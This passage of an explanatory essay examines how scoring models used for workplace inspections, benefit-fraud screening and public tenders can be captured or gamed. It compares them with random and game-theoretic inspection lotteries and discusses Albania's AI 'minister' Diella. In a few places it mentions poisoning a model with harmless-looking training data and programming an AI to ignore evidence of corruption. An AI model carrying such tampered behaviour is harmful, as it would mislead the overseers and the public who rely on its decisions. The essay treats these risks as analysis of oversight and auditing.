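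- the operator's instructions: it gets an official to add a filter that skips any site with a certificate from the industry's own safety association
- the people it scores: each plant finds out what raises its score and changes that, without making the work any safer

Lobbying over the objective is legal, unlike bribing the engineer or falsifying records, and it may even look responsible, since few people would object to a model that aims to prevent deaths. The data is especially hard to guard because reading through it won't reliably reveal tampering. Researchers have recently found that training data that looks harmless can shift a model's behavior.

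The vendor may also depend on another company. Many agencies will build their tools on a general-purpose model, and Abiri points out that the makers of such models increasingly set the guardrails for everyone who builds on them, without public authorization. One change by the maker could affect dozens of agencies at once, just as a shared score can exclude the same people everywhere. Abiri recommends public rulebooks and stable change logs. These would help, provided someone independent checks them against the system the agency actually runs.

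### One model or 300 strangers

A legislature of 300 people chosen by lot needs 151 votes to pass a law. Suppose 120 members already agree with a company, so it has to bribe another 31, and each person it tries to bribe has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95³¹, or about 20 percent. If the company has to bribe only one engineer, that chance is 95 percent.

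The agency could require four other people to approve every change to the model. If the company had to bribe all five, the chance that none of them would report it would still be about 77 percent. Having many members protects the legislature much less on a close question, where the company may need only two more votes. It also gives little protection against a biased briefing, which reaches all 300 members at once.

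A model has the advantage that an auditor can rerun it. If the inspectorate keeps every version, the auditor can run last year's workplaces through the old and new ones and see, for example, that 40 meatpacking plants have dropped off the inspection list. But a corrupted model can make thousands of bad decisions before anyone thinks to compare the versions.

### Why random inspections are hard to game

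Suppose a firm gains $10,000 by breaking a safety rule and pays a $200,000 fine if an inspector catches it. If the inspectorate visits 5 percent of firms at random, the expected fine is 0.05 × $200,000, or $10,000, which cancels out the gain. If the firm also has to give up the gain when caught, breaking the rule loses money on average. Knowing the odds, the list of firms and the method of drawing doesn't help the firm, because nobody knows the result in advance.

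Now suppose the inspectorate publishes a scoring formula and visits only the 5 percent of firms with the highest scores. The formula counts injuries among a firm's own employees. For $500 in fees, the firm can move its most dangerous jobs to agency workers, whose injuries appear in the agency's records instead. Its score drops below the cutoff, so its chance of a visit falls to zero and it makes $9,500 by breaking the rule.

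A workplace can sometimes lower its score without cheating. If the only way to lower it were to install guards on the machines, publishing the formula would make workplaces safer. An inspectorate that publishes its formula should therefore base the score on facts that are hard to fake, even if this makes the score somewhat less accurate.

Random inspections can also fail to deter. If inspectors notice only half of the violations at the sites they visit, the chance of a visit has to double to 10 percent to deter as well. A firm with only $50,000 in assets can't pay a $200,000 fine, so deterring it would take a 20 percent chance. But these problems affect scored inspections too, and more frequent visits or better inspectors can reduce them.

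### Secrecy and its cost

Agencies usually try to prevent gaming by keeping their scores secret. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions publishes a record of its model for Universal Credit advances, but withholds the model's name, its design, the datasets behind it and how often the department uses it, citing a section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects law enforcement. The rest of the record doesn't show which details of a claim make it look suspicious.

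Fraudsters may be able to work some of this out anyway. DWP lets people apply again after a refusal, which is fair to honest claimants but also lets organized criminals test the model. A gang could submit 20 requests that are identical except for one detail, included in only ten of them, and see which ones DWP pays at once. If DWP delays eight of the ten with the detail and one of the ten without it, the gang learns that the detail probably makes the model more likely to flag a request. DWP's random checks make such tests less informative, because a delay doesn't prove that the model flagged the request.

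Secrecy can also hide capture. If a formula is published and an official adds an exemption for a friend's firm, the firm's rivals can see it and complain. If the formula is secret, only insiders can see the exemption, and they can sell what they know about the rest. An agency can let a watchdog examine the model in confidence, as DWP did with the IMA, but then the public has to trust the watchdog.

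With a lottery, the agency can publish the whole method and keep only the names of the selected firms secret until the inspectors arrive. Keeping those names secret for a few days is much easier than keeping a model secret for as long as it is in use.

### When the best plan is random

However, an optimized system does not have to be predictable. A program can calculate the odds for each action and then choose at random according to those odds. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and it is often the best plan against opponents who watch and adapt.

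Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol. An attack would do $4 million of damage at terminal A if it is unguarded, $1 million at terminal B if it is unguarded, and none at a guarded terminal. The attacker watches long enough to learn how often the patrol guards each terminal, then attacks the one where the expected damage is greater.

| Plan | Chance that A is guarded | Expected damage if A is attacked | Expected damage if B is attacked | Damage to expect |
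|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 100% | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Equal lottery | 50% | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Best odds | 80% | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |

Let p be the chance that the patrol is at A. The expected damage, in millions of dollars, is 4(1 − p) at A and p at B. The attacker will choose the terminal with the larger expected damage, so the airport should make the two equal. Solving 4(1 − p) = p gives p = 0.8. The equal lottery does worst because it patrols both terminals equally often, even though an attack on A would do four times the damage.

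This is a simple security game, in which a defender commits to a set of odds and an attacker responds. The calculation already assumes that the attacker knows the odds, so publishing them does no harm in the model. The airport only needs to hide where the patrol will be today. An optimised system that randomises can therefore avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny.

Milind Tambe and his colleagues at the University of Southern California turned this theory into software. Los Angeles International Airport began using their ARMOR program in 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. Later versions scheduled US air marshals on flights and Coast Guard patrols in Boston's harbor.

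These systems are hard to evaluate because terrorist attacks are rare. In Boston, the researchers compared patrol records from before and after the change. The old patrols had followed a visible weekly pattern, and the new ones were much harder to predict. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers also judged the new schedules a better deterrent. These results show that the software made patrols less predictable, but they are only weak evidence that it prevented any attacks.

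Fare evasion is common enough that patrol schedules can be compared by counting the evaders caught. In a 2013 experiment on trains in Los Angeles, some officers followed schedules from a security game, while others followed an equally weighted random schedule that they could adjust using their own knowledge. The officers with the game's schedules caught more fare evaders, so optimised randomness outperformed something close to a plain lottery in a direct comparison. However, the experiment lasted only a few weeks, which gave passengers little time to adapt, and catching more evaders doesn't prove that fewer people evaded fares.

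### Better odds for inspections

The inspectorate could use the same approach. Suppose 9,000 of its 10,000 workplaces could each gain $2,000 by breaking a rule, the other 1,000 could each gain $20,000, and the fine is $200,000. Deterring the first group requires an inspection chance of just over 1 percent, or about 90 inspections. Deterring the second requires a chance of just over 10 percent, or about 100 inspections. The inspectorate could therefore deter everyone with about 190 inspections. An equal lottery would have to give every workplace the higher chance, which would use all 1,000 inspections.

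That is a large saving, but it depends on knowing which firms are in which group. If a firm from the second group can easily pass for one from the first, its chance of a visit drops to about 1 percent. Its expected fine is then about $2,000, so it will break the rule to gain $20,000. Firms can therefore still game the system wherever their chance of a visit depends on information they control. A minimum chance of 5 percent for every firm would limit the problem, because it would deter any firm that stood to gain less than $10,000, whatever it had told the inspectorate.

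### What a plain lottery still offers

An equal lottery doesn't need anyone to choose an objective. The airport's best odds depend on the estimate that an attack at A would do four times as much damage as one at B. Suppose an airline that uses terminal B wants more protection, and persuades officials to enter $4 million as the damage from an attack at either terminal. The program will then split the patrol equally, the attacker will choose A, and the expected damage will rise from $0.8 million to $2 million. Checking the daily draw will reveal nothing wrong, because the draw will correctly follow the odds the program set.

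Outsiders can check an equal lottery without trusting whoever built it, because they need only the list of cases and a publicly verifiable draw. With an optimised lottery, they can check that the draw followed the odds, but to check the odds themselves they need the data, the objective and someone who understands the method. An equal lottery can also be captured, because someone has to decide which cases go on the list, but an unfair omission from that list is much easier to notice than a wrong number among thousands of model weights.

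The drawback of an equal lottery is that it ignores both need and risk. It gives a family in a shelter the same chance of a flat as one in a cramped apartment. The injuries that OSHA could have averted through better targeting show how large this loss can be, and many people would rightly see it as worse than some risk of capture.

Even a captured model might find more violations than a lottery. In the inspectorate's original example, 1,000 scored visits found 150 violations and 1,000 random visits found 50. If an industry with 2,000 sites and 100 of the 500 violations got permanently low scores for all its members, and the model's total fell to 120, the model would still find more than twice as many violations as the lottery.

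But the industry's sites would soon learn that inspectors never come. If the share breaking the rules then rose from 5 to 20 percent, they would have 400 violations instead of 100, and the 300 new violations would far outweigh the 70 extra ones the model finds. Under the lottery, each of these sites would still have a 10 percent chance of a visit. So capture does most damage when it gives a group complete immunity, and assigning even a small share of inspections at random can prevent that.

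The inspectorate could choose 500 sites by lot and 500 by score. The lottery would give every workplace at least a 5 percent chance of a visit, and inspectors would find about 25 violations at the sites it selected. The 500 highest-scoring sites should yield at least 75 more, half of the model's original 150. The total would be at least 100, up to 50 fewer than with scores alone, but no lobbyist, vendor or official could promise a firm that inspectors would never visit. The random visits would also serve as a holdout.

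### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has made perhaps the boldest claim about AI and capture. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system, would become a minister. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that it would make all decisions on public tenders. Rama promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption. He argued partly that Diella had no personal interests and "no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania", according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025).

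Diella's position is largely symbolic in law. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for the system, Tirana Times (2025) reported. The constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

Diella's practical powers were also far smaller than announced. In February 2026 it was still technically a chatbot, and an IT expert said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Albania's economy minister has since set autumn 2027 as the target for using AI in procurement (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

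The plans for Diella are still ambitious. In the speech where he said that people would keep making the decisions, Rama also described Diella assembling a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers. The Media and Information Agency also quotes him as saying that Diella is being prepared to help with technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Each of these tasks can determine who wins a tender. A specification that only one company can meet settles the result before anyone compares the offers, so a system that drafts specifications could greatly influence who wins even if an official signs every contract.

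### Who built and ran Diella

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) created Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. AKSHI also runs the government's online portal, public databases and IT systems. It therefore controls at least two of the five points, the data and the operator's instructions. AKSHI itself buys large amounts of technology through public tenders.

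In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse the agency's director and deputy director of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025).

By August 2026, prosecutors had charged both of them and two technology company owners, but had not indicted anyone. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, describes alleged kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

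These allegations are unproven and don't show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they do show why "no cousins" is a poor argument. The people who run a chatbot have relatives, and those people can act through it. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a reprint of a New York Times article, raises the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or give it inaccurate data. An academic interviewed for the article said that only time would tell, but was somewhat reassured by the government's decision not to interfere in the investigation.

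Inaccurate data may be the more serious danger, because a rigged tender can look normal in the records. Rama said the share of procurement procedures without open competition had fallen from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent. He also said only 23 percent of contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. If these figures are right, ordinary reforms achieved a lot before Diella had any role.

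But according to Politiko, three people in the AKSHI case are accused of issuing fictitious invoices or taking part in tenders as fake competitors. A tender with two fake rivals counts as competitive in statistics like Rama's. A model trained on the same records would probably classify it as legitimate.

Complaints from losing bidders are also an unreliable safeguard. Prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders, according to IntelliNews. AKSHI had already faced criticism for holding secret tenders on national security grounds, and that secrecy would make problems even harder for outsiders to spot.

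The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, argues that the country's plans are more ambitious than its legal, institutional and technical foundations can support. An audit would prove little if AKSHI kept the only copy of the logs and chose which tenders to show the auditors.

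Albania could start with random audits, which are much simpler than an AI minister. It could publicly draw a sample of recent tenders, including AKSHI's own, and send them to investigators who don't answer to AKSHI or the prime minister. The investigators would interview the losing bidders in private and check whether they were real competitors. This would catch some rigged tenders that nobody dared to complain about, and it would give Albania an estimate of how common rigging is, which anyone would need to tell whether Diella reduces it.
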